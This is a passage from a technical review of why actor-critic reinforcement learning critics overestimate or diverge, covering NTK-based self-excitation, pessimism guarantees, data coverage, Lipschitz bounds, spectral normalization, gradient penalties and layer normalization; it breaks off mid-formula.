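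New data also has to cover the actions the current policy would take. Voelcker and colleagues replaced 5 percent of each training batch with transitions from a learned simulator, which predicted the result of the current policy's action. This closed the gap between the critic's error on set-aside records and its error on the policy's own actions, and the early overestimation disappeared. When they simulated random actions instead, performance fell to about the level without simulated data.

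### Learning from someone else's actions

Offline learning removes the correction that new data provides. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two DDPG agents on Hopper simultaneously with the same data, but only one chose the actions. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. In another test, an agent trained on a million records from an expert soon began to prefer actions the expert hadn't taken. Its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

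In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) found that bootstrapping is not the root of the problem. They paired an active and a passive agent on 57 Atari games, with both learning from identical batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed. On four of the games, the researchers then gave it the active agent's targets, so that it no longer bootstrapped from its own estimates. It stopped overestimating relative to the active agent, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games.

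In a further test, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned to predict the returns in that agent's records without bootstrapping. Its predictions were accurate for typical actions but poor for rare ones. A policy that chose the actions with the highest predicted returns then did far worse than the original agent. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that poor generalization to actions with little data causes the problem and bootstrapping amplifies it. Reward models don't bootstrap, so they avoid the amplification but are still vulnerable to poor generalization.

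More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Taking 10 to 20 percent of its training data from its own play removed most of the deficit, and taking half removed all of it.

### How generalization can drive scores upward

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, explain how scores can grow without limit when no new data arrives. They use the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how strongly training on one input changes a network's output at another. For two inputs x and x′, each a state with an action, it is

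k(x, x′) = ∇_θ Q(x) · ∇_θ Q(x′),

the inner product of the score's slopes with respect to the critic's weights θ. A small update that raises the score at x by some amount changes the score at x′ by k(x, x′)/k(x, x) times as much.

In the background section's example, the walker's present action scored 176 against a target of 180.7, a gap of 4.7. An update might raise the present score by 0.47, a tenth of that gap. If the next action's score rises half as much, the target rises by 0.23 and the gap shrinks to 4.46. But if the next action's score rises 1.2 times as much, the target rises by 0.56 and the gap grows to 4.79. The following update will then be larger and widen the gap again. Yue and colleagues call this *self-excitation*.

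With a single record, each update multiplies the gap by

1 + η[γk(x*, x) − k(x, x)],

where x is the recorded state and action, x* is the next state with the actor's choice in it, and η is the learning rate. The gap grows whenever γk(x*, x) is larger than k(x, x). For a whole dataset, the bracket becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair of records. The *Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure* (SEEM) is this matrix's largest eigenvalue, which gives the growth rate of the fastest-growing pattern of gaps. If it is positive, the theory predicts divergence.

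The prediction held up well in Yue and colleagues' experiments on offline robot data. When they varied the discount factor, the runs that diverged were those with a positive SEEM. For a two-layer network under plain gradient descent, the theory also predicts that one divided by the score will fall to zero in a straight line, which makes it possible to calculate when the score will become infinite. They fitted the line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and correctly predicted a collapse at step 605.

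An update to a ReLU network can change its output at a distant input more than at the input it trained on. Far from the data, ReLU networks become linear functions, so a small change in slope near the data produces a large change in output far away. In a two-dimensional example, an update at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Extreme actions therefore tend to get extreme scores, and when values diverged, the policy's actions had moved to the edge of the permitted range. For the walker, this would mean torques near −1 or 1. The actor can then stay at the edge, without further search, while the scores keep climbing. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations within each layer, kept an update's influence close to its own input and prevented this divergence.

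The theory leaves out the slow target networks that most algorithms use and doesn't cover online learning, where new records keep changing the kernel. It also assumes that the policy's actions and the kernel's direction settle, which Yue and colleagues observed but couldn't fully explain. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) cautions more generally that kernel theory usually rests on assumptions that don't fit reinforcement learning. Still, the approach has proved useful beyond its first setting. *AdamO* (2026) applies a similar criterion to Adam, the most common optimizer in reinforcement learning, and reports that values exploded on a simulated hand task where the criterion indicates growth.

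### Divergence on familiar data

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, found that a critic can diverge even on its own training data. They gave SAC 1,000 records of random actions in a simple task, Finger-spin, then ran 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before collecting more data. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no true value can exceed 100. The critic's scores for actions in the buffer started at a reasonable level but then grew drastically. The longer this phase lasted, the longer the agent took to start learning afterwards, though many runs recovered.

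Hussing and colleagues suspected that overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions started the divergence. To test this, they penalized the actor for straying from the recorded actions. The divergence became much smaller but didn't stop. SAC already used the lower of two critics' scores, the usual remedy for overestimation, and that hadn't stopped the divergence either.

The optimizer also affected the divergence. Adam combines momentum, which carries each update partly in the direction of earlier ones, with a rescaling of each step by the recent size of the gradients. In networks with a smoother activation function than ReLU, gradient descent with momentum but no rescaling almost eliminated the divergence, while RMSProp, which rescales but has no momentum, made it worse. The comparison was less clear with ReLUs because the actor diverged under plain gradient descent.

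A small change to the critic solved the problem more completely. The critic's last hidden layer produces a vector of features, φ, which the output layer combines into a value estimate. Hussing and colleagues divided this vector by its length, φ/‖φ‖, so that it always has length 1 and only the output layer can set the scale of the estimates. After 100,000 updates on the same 1,000 records, this critic's estimates were still about the right size, and the agent began learning as soon as new data arrived.

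This evidence limits how far the comparison with adversarial attacks can go. If the actor were merely finding the critic's mistakes, one would expect accurate scores on the recorded actions and errors elsewhere. Instead the critic failed to fit its own data. Changing the optimizer or normalizing the features prevented this, although the actor was still looking for the highest score. Hussing and colleagues therefore describe the divergence as largely an optimization failure that unfamiliar actions trigger. The actor still has a part in it, since keeping its actions near the data helped. (The penalty only discouraged unfamiliar actions, so the test can't show how much divergence would remain without any.)

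A stable critic can still be inaccurate. The dog-walking critic that gave wrong values to the current policy's actions also had normalized features. Its values didn't diverge, but early overestimation took a long time to fade.

### Early signs of failure

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) examines which training runs will fail. Its critics were large, with two layers of 2,048 units and no normalization. A run counted as failed when the critic's loss passed 100 million, its average score passed a million in magnitude, or either stopped being a valid number. With four updates per simulator step, 31 of 64 SAC runs on Walker2d failed within 80,000 steps, though the runs differed only in their random seeds. By then the scores were around 100,000, whereas a walker that ran at 5 metres per second forever would have a true value of about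 600, leaving aside SAC's bonus for variety.

Score growth between steps 5,000 and 15,000 was a good predictor of which runs would fail sooner. Among pairs of runs whose order of failure was known, the run with faster early growth failed first 78 percent of the time on Walker2d and 98 percent on Ant, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the Walker2d runs that eventually failed, scores at step 15,000 still had to grow by a median factor of 122 before failure.

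The share of inactive units, which researchers often monitor as a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn, predicted failure no better than chance. On HalfCheetah, the robot's return kept improving even when more than three quarters of the critic's units were inactive, and none of these critics failed. A fall in the variety of the critic's features after learning began was a better predictor of failure, about as good as score growth.

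These findings apply to a deliberately fragile setup. With ordinary 256-unit layers and smaller batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs failed within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step. The forecast was also no better than chance for TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues' two-critic successor to DDPG.

Bu and colleagues also ran 32 new Walker2d seeds with and without layer normalization. The plain critic failed in 17 runs and the normalized critic in none, and normalization slowed early score growth in 31 of the 32 pairs. But in the 15 pairs where neither critic failed, the median return late in training was 84.8 with normalization and 251.7 without it. This comparison somewhat favours the plain critic because it excludes the runs in which that critic failed. Normalization also doesn't always lower returns, since Hussing and colleagues' version raised average returns across 15 tasks at high update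 rates.

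## What a value estimate must satisfy to withstand a strong optimizer

A critic whose scores stay finite can still lead the actor to a bad policy. Maximizing the scores is guaranteed to be safe only if they are not far too high for any policy, though they can be far too low for almost all policies.

### A one-sided guarantee

Let score(π) be the estimated return of a policy π and value(π) its true return. Suppose that

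1. no policy in the search set scores more than e above its value, and
2. the search set contains a comparison policy π_c that scores at most d below its value.

Then the highest-scoring policy, π̂, is worth at most e + d less than the comparison policy:

value(π̂) ≥ score(π̂) − e ≥ score(π_c) − e ≥ value(π_c) − d − e.

The left step follows from the limit on overestimation, the middle step from π̂ having the highest score, and the right step from the accuracy of the comparison policy's score.

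For example, suppose the walker has a known gait worth 200, which the critic scores at 190, and the critic overrates no gait by more than 5. Maximizing the score then yields a gait worth at least 185. This holds even if the critic underrates every other gait by 100. In that case, however, the search will miss a gait worth 240, because it scores only 140. The same proof applies to choosing among actions in one state or among answers to one prompt.

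Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a slightly more general version, which uses whichever comparison policy gives the best bound. No tighter bound holds in general. For example, suppose two options are worth 0 and 1, but both score 1. Then e is 1 and d is 0, and an optimizer that picks the option worth 0 loses exactly 1.

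If all true values lie between 0 and 250, a critic can avoid overestimation by scoring every policy 0. But it then underestimates the gait worth 200 by 200, so the guarantee ensures only a value of at least 0, and the optimizer has no basis for choosing between policies.

Adding 10 to every score raises e by 10 and lowers d by 10 (d can be negative), so the guarantee stays the same. The guarantee can therefore apply to reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero.

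### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually train and test a critic on its average error. Suppose a critic scores a million actions and is exactly right about all but one, which it overrates by 1,000. Its mean error is 0.001, and its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is only 1. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen actions has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the problem. But an optimizer that always finds the highest score will pick the overrated action unless another action is truly better by more than 1,000.

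Suppose a critic overrates one bad action in a million. A weak search may never find it. If best-of-16 draws its candidates uniformly, they include the bad action in about one of every 60,000 searches. If the search draws a million candidates instead, the chance is 63 percent. A critic that is safe with one optimizer can therefore be unsafe with a stronger one.

Buckman and colleagues argue that most real problems resemble this example. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and a dataset of realistic size leaves the values of most policies uncertain, so some bad policies will get high scores by chance.

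Experiments tested this on four miniature Atari-style games, with 500,000 recorded steps each. An algorithm that took its estimates at face value did well when the records came from random play and poorly when they came from a near-optimal player. Expert records contain the results of good moves, which keeps d small, but little about other moves, so e can be large. A pessimistic algorithm matched the expert and improved on it somewhat when the data were more varied. In Freeway, however, it barely beat imitation, even on mixed data from which the first algorithm learned to play almost perfectly.

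### What the data must cover

A small average error does limit a policy's error if the data contain enough of what the policy does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, measures this with a coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. The average size of the errors the policy meets is at most C times the average on the data. In the example above, a policy that always takes the bad action has a C of one million on uniform data. The average error is 0.001, so the bound is 1,000, which equals the overestimate.

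For a critic, such errors also accumulate over time, growing by a factor of up to 100 when γ = 0.99. If the critic's scores miss their targets by an average of 0.001 points in the data, the estimated return can be off by up to 1 point when C is 10 and up to 100 points when C is 1,000.

Limiting e in this way requires C to be moderate for every policy in the search set. In some problems, no dataset can achieve that. For example, a game with 20 turns and a choice of two moves on each has about a million lines of play, and for any dataset, at least one line has a C of a million or more. For the proof, it is enough to limit overestimation at the policy the optimizer picks, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

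Best-of-N is a convenient special case because choosing among N candidates makes any given answer at most N times as likely as it was under the original policy. For a single answer, the average overestimate under best-of-16 is therefore at most 16 times the average size of the error on the original policy's answers. These factors multiply over successive decisions, so best-of-4 at each of 20 decisions can make a sequence of choices up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. Few cases come near this limit, but the bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee for long tasks like those on which best-of-4 ruined MolmoAct2's performance.

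### Pessimism

Another way to prevent overestimation is to lower the scores where data are scarce. Suppose 1,000 trials put one gait's value between 98 and 102, and a single trial puts another's between 80 and 180. The midpoints are 100 and 130, so an ordinary maximizer picks the second gait. A pessimistic one compares the lower ends, 98 and 80, and picks the first. If the intervals are right, no lower end exceeds the true value, so e is 0, and d is at most the width of the comparison gait's interval. The chosen gait is therefore at most 4 points worse than the well-tested one, but it may be much worse than the other gait.

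Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built this idea into an actor-critic algorithm:

1. For the current policy, the critic searches the value functions that fit the data within a set tolerance and returns the one that gives the policy the lowest return.
2. The actor makes each action more or less likely according to its score under that function.
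3. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs a random mixture of the policies it has produced.

They proved that, with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most the sum of three terms: the uncertainty about the comparison policy, an error for values that the critic can't represent, and an optimization error that shrinks as T grows. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the uncertainty term, apart from logarithmic factors. The critic's estimate of the total return from the starting state is a lower bound (up to the representation error) for every policy the actor can produce, but its scores for individual actions may still be too high.

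Because the comparison policy can be any policy, the guarantee remains useful when the data don't cover the best one. Zanette and Wainwright (2022) express a similar result as a trade-off in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their learned policy's return is at least the highest value of return minus uncertainty among all the policies considered. If one gait has a return of 200 with an uncertainty of 10, and another has a return of 240 with an uncertainty of 80, the learned policy's return is at least 190.

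Pessimism can also work with the kind of feedback that reward models learn from. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies data in which each complete run has only one label, such as a final score, or in which a person compares two runs. When the aim is to maximize the sum of the rewards, a pessimistic actor-critic succeeds if the data cover the best policy, but the number of runs it needs grows with the fourth power of run length.

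However, if a run counts only when every step succeeds, any algorithm may need about 2ᴴ runs of H steps. Suppose the recorded policy picks at random between a right and a wrong action at each of 30 steps. Each right action appears in half of the runs, so C is only 2, but only about one run in a billion gets every step right.

### What the critic must be able to represent

All these guarantees rely on assumptions about the functions the critic can express, and it isn't enough to assume that those functions include the true values. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which a critic with one adjustable parameter diverges despite unlimited data and perfect fitting, even though it could represent the true values exactly.

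A two-state example shows how a critic's error can grow when it is repeatedly fitted to targets computed from its own estimates. Both states lead to the second one and no step earns a reward, so both true values are 0. The critic scores the first state θ and the second 2θ, which is correct when θ = 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the target for both states is 1.98θ. The critic can't give the two states equal scores unless both are 0, so it can't match both targets. With equal amounts of data from each state, the least-squares fit makes the new θ 1.188 times the old one. After 100 rounds, an initial θ of 1 has grown to about 30 million.

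The usual remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that the critic can express the targets computed from any function it can express. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a pessimistic guarantee from this assumption without requiring the data to cover every policy.

For algorithms that learn the values of optimal play, as Q-learning does, even completeness and good coverage of the best policy are not enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves this with an example in which the learner is given four functions, one of which gives the optimal values. The learner first chooses between two actions with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 + Δ. The better action leads to room B and the other to room A, through one of a great many intermediate states.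 In room B, action z gives a reward of 1. In room A, z gives no reward, while one of x and y gives 1 and the other −2. The data from both rooms contain only action z.

With optimal play both rooms are worth 1, so the optimal values of the two first actions differ only by Δ. But a learner that can't tell x from y has to play z, which loses it a full point if it ends up in room A. The records cover single steps, and the same intermediate state rarely appears in two of them, so the learner can't use them to work out which first action leads where. It has to compare the first rewards instead, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01.

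The scores in this example are accurate for optimal play but not for what the learner will do. The worse first action has an optimal value of 1.5 but earns only 0.5 when followed by z. So e in the guarantee has to measure overestimation against the return of the policy that will run. Liu and colleagues show that learning becomes feasible again under extra conditions, such as a clear gap between the best action and the next best, or an objective that penalizes departures from a reference policy.

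Pessimism can go wrong when it applies to the world as a whole instead of to each action. Suppose the data leave two possibilities. In the first, action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Some earlier algorithms assume the possibility with the lower best value, which is the second, and choose y. If the first is true, they lose a full point. An algorithm that compares each action's worst case, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, chooses x and loses at most 0.02.

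### What can be checked for a neural network

The comparison policy's score is the easiest part to check, because one can run the policy and compare its returns with the score. If that policy produced an offline dataset, the dataset already contains its returns.

Limits on overestimation are much harder to verify. Running the final policy shows whether the critic overestimated its value, but the policy has to act first, which may be unacceptable in medicine. Coverage depends on which states a policy would visit, and so, as Jiang and Xie point out, on the environment's unknown dynamics. Bellman completeness must hold for every function the network can express, so a test can refute it but not confirm it. A larger network may not help, because it can express more functions and therefore has more targets to match.

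Pessimism needs valid confidence intervals. For neural networks, Buckman and colleagues knew of only a trivial one, the full range of possible values. Five years later, Jiang and Xie still describe such intervals as hard to obtain beyond simple linear models. A common shortcut treats the network's last layer as a fixed set of features and applies the linear formula, but the resulting intervals are no longer guaranteed to be valid. Jiang and Xie also list the separate actor network as an open problem. The efficient algorithms with proofs adjust the action probabilities in each state independently, whereas an actor like DDPG's has to trade off errors in one state against errors in another.

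### Four questions for any proposed remedy

Practical methods therefore use substitutes, such as smoother critics, disagreement among several critics, or penalties for unfamiliar actions. The guarantee suggests four questions to ask about each substitute.

1. *Does the method bound the error against the true value, or only the network's own variation?* A critic that scores every action 200 doesn't vary at all, but it can be wrong by any amount.

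2. *Over what set does the bound hold?* It has to include everything the optimizer can reach. A bound for recorded actions doesn't cover an actor that can choose any torques between −1 and 1.

3. *How tight is the bound?* Take a table of a million state-action pairs with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and 100 samples of each pair. A standard formula that Buckman and colleagues give limits the error of a single update to about 30 points with 95 percent confidence. Added up over time, this allows an error of about 3,000, although no true value can exceed 100. Reducing the total to 10 would take almost 9 million samples of each pair.

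4. *Does the bound still hold after the optimizer has adapted to it?* An interval with 95 percent confidence for any one policy may fail for 50,000 policies out of a million, and the optimizer will favour those whose scores are too high. Statistically, the cure can be cheap. If every policy has its own data, intervals that hold for all million at once need to be only about 2.2 times as wide. But a bound that someone has merely tested on earlier policies offers no such protection, because the optimizer can move to policies where it fails.

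## Lipschitz control and normalization of the critic

The simplest of these substitutes limits how quickly the critic's score can change as the action changes. If the score is nearly correct for a recorded action, and neither it nor the true value changes quickly, the score must also be nearly correct for similar actions.

### A bound that grows with distance

A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit change of input. Let x₀ be a recorded state and action that the critic scores at most e₀ above the true value. Let L₁ be the critic's Lipschitz constant and L₂ that of the true value. For any other input x at a distance d from x₀,

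score(x) ≤ score(x₀) + L₁d ≤ value(x₀) + e₀ + L₁d ≤ value(x) + e₀ + (L₁ + L₂)d.

The left step uses the limit on the critic's slope, the middle step uses the critic's error at the record, and the right step uses the limit on the true value's slope. The overestimate at x is therefore at most e₀ + (L₁ + L₂)d.

Suppose the critic and the true value both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 point per unit of distance, and the walker's six torques change while its state stays fixed. The overestimate can then grow by at most 0.2 points at a distance of 0.1 from a recorded action, 4 points at a distance of 2, and 9.8 points at a distance of 4.9, which spans the whole action range. It grows by these full amounts if the critic's score rises by 1 point per unit in a direction in which the true value falls by 1.

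This bound holds for every input at once, so a stronger search can't find an input that violates it. But it requires four quantities, and three of them are hard to get. Keeping the distance small takes a lot of data. Placing a record within 0.1 of every possible action in a single state would take at least 12 million records, and the state adds 17 more dimensions. The error e₀ isn't available from training because the critic bootstraps, so measuring it requires running the policy from x₀. L₂ depends on the environment and the policy, so changing the critic doesn't affect it.

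Forcing L₁ down also raises e₀ when the true value is steeper than the critic is allowed to be. If two recorded actions lie 1 unit apart and have true values of 100 and 110, a critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1 must be wrong by at least 4.5 on one of them. A small constant also means little by itself, because dividing all scores by 10 makes the constant ten times smaller but leaves the same action with the highest score.

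### How steep true values can be

Suppose two copies of the walker start a small distance δ apart and follow the same policy. Let L_r be the largest change in reward per unit of distance between states, and L_p the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance, including the policy's reaction. The first rewards differ by at most L_rδ, the next by L_rL_pδ, and so on. With discounting, the values differ by at most

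L_rδ(1 + γL_p + γ²L_p² + …) = L_rδ / (1 − γL_p),

provided γL_p is less than 1. Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same limit for the values of optimal play. They show that if one estimate has a constant L, the next Bellman update has a constant of at most L_r + γL_pL, and repeated updates settle at L_r/(1 − γL_p).

With γ = 0.99, the limit is very sensitive to L_p:

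| L_p | Limit on the value's Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 L_r |
| 1 | 100 L_r |
| 1.005 | 198 L_r |
| 1.01 | 10,000 L_r |
| 1.0102 or more | none |

The walker's reward includes its forward speed, so L_r is about 1. Even if nearby walks never drift apart, the value may change by 100 points per unit of state. If a unit of torque can move the next state by half a unit, the value may change by about 50 points per unit of torque. An action 0.1 away from a recorded one can then add 5 points to the overestimate through L₂ alone.

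However, walks that start from similar states do drift apart. For a weight balanced on a one-metre pole, a small tilt grows by a factor of about 1.025 every 0.008 seconds, the walker's time step. The formula then gives no limit unless the policy keeps correcting the tilt. Contacts are worse, because a foot that catches the ground and one that just clears it have very different speeds a moment later. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), which studies learned safety filters, names contacts as one reason such limits can be weak. Walker2d's rules also create a jump in value, because the episode ends once the tilt passes 1 radian, while a robot just under that limit may still earn more reward.

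The value may still be smooth when the formula fails. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an example in which states and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1. An action above the current state leads to state 1, and one below it leads to state 0, so a tiny change in either the state or the action can reverse the outcome. But if the goal is to reach state 1, every state has the same value, because action 1 always succeeds.

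*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) gives a less strict condition, based on the long-run average growth rate λ of small differences instead of the worst single step. The value has a finite Lipschitz constant at a state if λ is below −ln γ, or about 1 percent per step for γ = 0.99. If λ is higher, the best limit that holds in general is proportional to dᵖ, where p = −ln γ/λ. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the same exponent. For the falling pole, p is about 0.4, so a record 1,000 times closer tightens the limit only about 16-fold.

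A lower discount factor permits faster growth. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) studied values that measure whether a vehicle can reach a target safely. In its drone-racing and highway tests, γ = 0.95 kept the value function Lipschitz and sped up learning, whereas larger factors could make the value function discontinuous. For the walker, though, γ = 0.95 would make a reward 100 steps away count only 0.6 percent as much as an immediate one.

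How steep a value function can be also depends on how value is defined. For a safety value defined as the smallest safety margin along a trajectory, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* proves that the value's Lipschitz constant is at most max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_p)} times the margin's. With L_p = 1, the safety value is no steeper than the margin, while a sum of rewards can be 100 times as steep as the reward. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call the growth of differences over time *compounding variations* and show that a steep learned reward can make the value's slope grow very large.

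In most problems, then, L₂ is unknown. Recorded returns can give a lower bound on it but not an upper bound, because it could be larger between the records. The methods below control only L₁ or some related property of the critic.

### Spectral normalization

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The most that a matrix W can stretch any vector is its *spectral norm*, ‖W‖. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so

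L₁ ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices. If three layers have norms of 5, 4 and 5, the constant is at most 100. *Spectral normalization* divides each matrix by its norm, which reduces this bound to 1. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives a version of the formula for other activation functions.

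Computing the norms exactly at every update would be slow, so the method uses *power iteration*. It keeps a vector for each weight matrix W, multiplies the vector by W and then by W's transpose, and rescales it to length 1. Repeating this turns the vector toward the direction that W stretches most. One round per update is usually enough because the weights change slowly. The estimated norm never exceeds the true one, so dividing W by the estimate may leave its norm slightly above 1.

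The product of the layers' norms can also be far larger than the network's actual Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies one feature by 10 and a second feature by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together the layers leave both features unchanged, so their Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 100. Normalizing every layer therefore rules out many networks that are already smooth.

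Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, used spectral normalization to control the slope that reaches the actor. They trained SAC from camera images on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each and 500,000 samples per run. Replacing the usual small critic and actor with deeper networks often lowered performance, sometimes catastrophically. On a task where the deeper networks failed, the critic's training loss grew dramatically, whereas overfitting would have reduced it. The gradients of the actor and critic also grew and spiked. With spectral normalization in all but the first and last layers of each network, learning became stable and performance improved on nearly every task. Layer normalization alone hadn't been enough, since the deeper networks already contained it. Because the experiment applied spectral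 normalization to both the critic and the actor, it doesn't separate the effects on each.

Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, normalized only the layer before the output in agents that play Atari games. On a scale where a human player scores 100, the mean score of deep Q-learning over 54 games rose from 358 to 720 and the median from 119 to 178. For C51, which predicts a whole distribution of returns, the mean rose from 779 to 1,073 and the median from 182 to 248. Normalized C51 therefore beat Rainbow, which adds several other improvements to C51 and has a published mean of 855 and median of 227.

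Constraining every layer made the agents worse, and in a five-layer network, normalizing more than half of the layers was enough to harm learning. Gogianu and colleagues give as a reason that true values need not be smooth, which also applies to the walker. In Pong, a movement that doesn't matter while the ball is far away can lose the point when the ball is close to the paddle.

Smoothness doesn't explain most of the gain, either. Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 agents on miniature Atari-style games and recorded the steepest slope of each agent's scores over 100,000 steps of play. Normalizing some of the layers often produced a network that was no smoother than the original but still played better. The link between smoothness and performance was strong in Space Invaders and absent in Breakout. A direct penalty on the slope generally lowered performance and at best made no difference.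 Changing the optimizer's updates as normalization would have, while leaving the network itself unconstrained, recovered most of the benefit. Rosca (2023), one of the same researchers, reaches the same conclusion in the thesis *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*.

These agents compare a short list of actions and have no separate actor, so the result doesn't rule out Bjorck and colleagues' explanation for actors that follow the critic's gradient. But it means that better performance after spectral normalization is poor evidence that a bound on L₁ caused the improvement.

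### Penalizing steep slopes

A *gradient penalty* leaves the weights free and adds a term to the critic's loss wherever its slope is too steep. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, used the average of

λ · max(0, ‖∇ₐQ(s, a)‖ − 1)²,

which costs nothing as long as the score changes by no more than 1 point per unit of torque. They added it to TD3+BC, an offline algorithm whose actor raises the critic's score and also imitates the recorded actions.

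TD3+BC failed on datasets that mixed expert records with random ones. As the actor improved, it moved toward expert behaviour everywhere, including in states that only the random policy had visited. Its actions there were out-of-distribution, and the critic's slope exploded. The scores for Walker2d, where an expert scores about 100, show how abruptly this happened:

| Share of random records | TD3+BC | With both changes |
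|---|---|---|
| 0% | 104.5 | 102.9 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 104.1 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 104.3 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 104.4 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 100.2 |

The second change makes the policy imitate recorded actions less closely when the critic scores them poorly. When Gao and colleagues tested the changes separately on the datasets with 30 and 50 percent random records, the penalty prevented complete failure, and the relaxed imitation brought the score back to the expert's level. Plain TD3+BC needed neither change on Hopper, where it scored about 112 with every mixture.

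They justify the penalty with a theorem that limits the true slope to √N · L_r/(1 − γL), where N is the number of torques, L_r is here the reward's slope with respect to the action, and L limits how much a change in one action alters the next. For six torques and L = 0.9, this comes to 22 L_r. The theorem therefore supports some limit on the slope, but not a limit of 1. The penalty acts only at sampled actions, so it doesn't guarantee that the critic is smooth at every action an actor may choose. In practice, sampling recorded, random or current-policy actions worked equally well. Penalizing the slope with respect to the state worked much worse.

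Another method makes the critic smooth only near the states the agent uses. It uses an adversarial attack to find a small change to the state that changes the critic's score a lot, then trains the critic to reduce that difference. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) applied this method to agents that train partly on a learned simulator. If the simulator's next state is off by ε, the critic's target is off by up to γL₁ε, so a steep critic magnifies the simulator's errors.

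On five simulated robots with eight seeds each, an agent with one simulator and this local smoothing matched or beat an agent with an ensemble of seven. On Humanoid, the single-simulator agent reached the ensemble's final performance in about 60 percent of the steps. Random changes to the state helped much less than adversarial ones. Spectral normalization, which limits the slope everywhere, helped little on Humanoid, Ant and Walker. On Walker, it made the errors in the targets as small as local smoothing did only when the limit was so strict that performance fell sharply.

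A useful critic may have to be steep, even in a simpler task such as balancing a pole on a cart. In that task, the critic fitted its targets far better as the limit on its constant rose from 100 to 1,000, and the agent did best with limits between 1,000 and 4,000. These limits come from products of layer norms, so the real constants may be much smaller. But if L₁ is only known to be below 1,000, the critic's part of the distance bound is 100 points at a distance of 0.1.

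An actor that follows the critic's slope needs that slope to be accurate, and keeping it small doesn't ensure this. Even when the critic's scores are accurate, their slope can be badly wrong. For example, an error of 0.1 × sin(100a), where a is the action, never exceeds 0.1 points, but its slope reaches 10. Limiting the error's second derivative prevents this. If the error never exceeds e and its second derivative never exceeds B, its slope is at most 2√(eB), given a wide enough range of actions on either side. With e = 0.1 and B = 1, that limit is 0.63. *Neural Actor--Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) applies this kind of control by penalizing the critic's higher derivatives with respect to the action. Its analysis assumes that the data cover the actions, so it doesn't extend to actions far from the data.

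*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) proves that the best action moves by at most M/μ per unit change of state. M limits how fast the critic's slope with respect to the action changes with the state, and μ is the critic's minimum curvature around its peak. Flattening the critic therefore doesn't steady the actor if μ shrinks along with M. On a nearly flat critic, a small change of state can move the peak a long way.

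### Layer normalization

*Layer normalization* works on the network's activations instead of its weights. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Whatever the input, a layer of n units then produces a vector ψ of length √n at most. If the next steps are a ReLU and an output layer with weights w, then

|Q(s, a)| = |w · ReLU(ψ)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ReLU(ψ)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ‖ ≤ √n ‖w‖,

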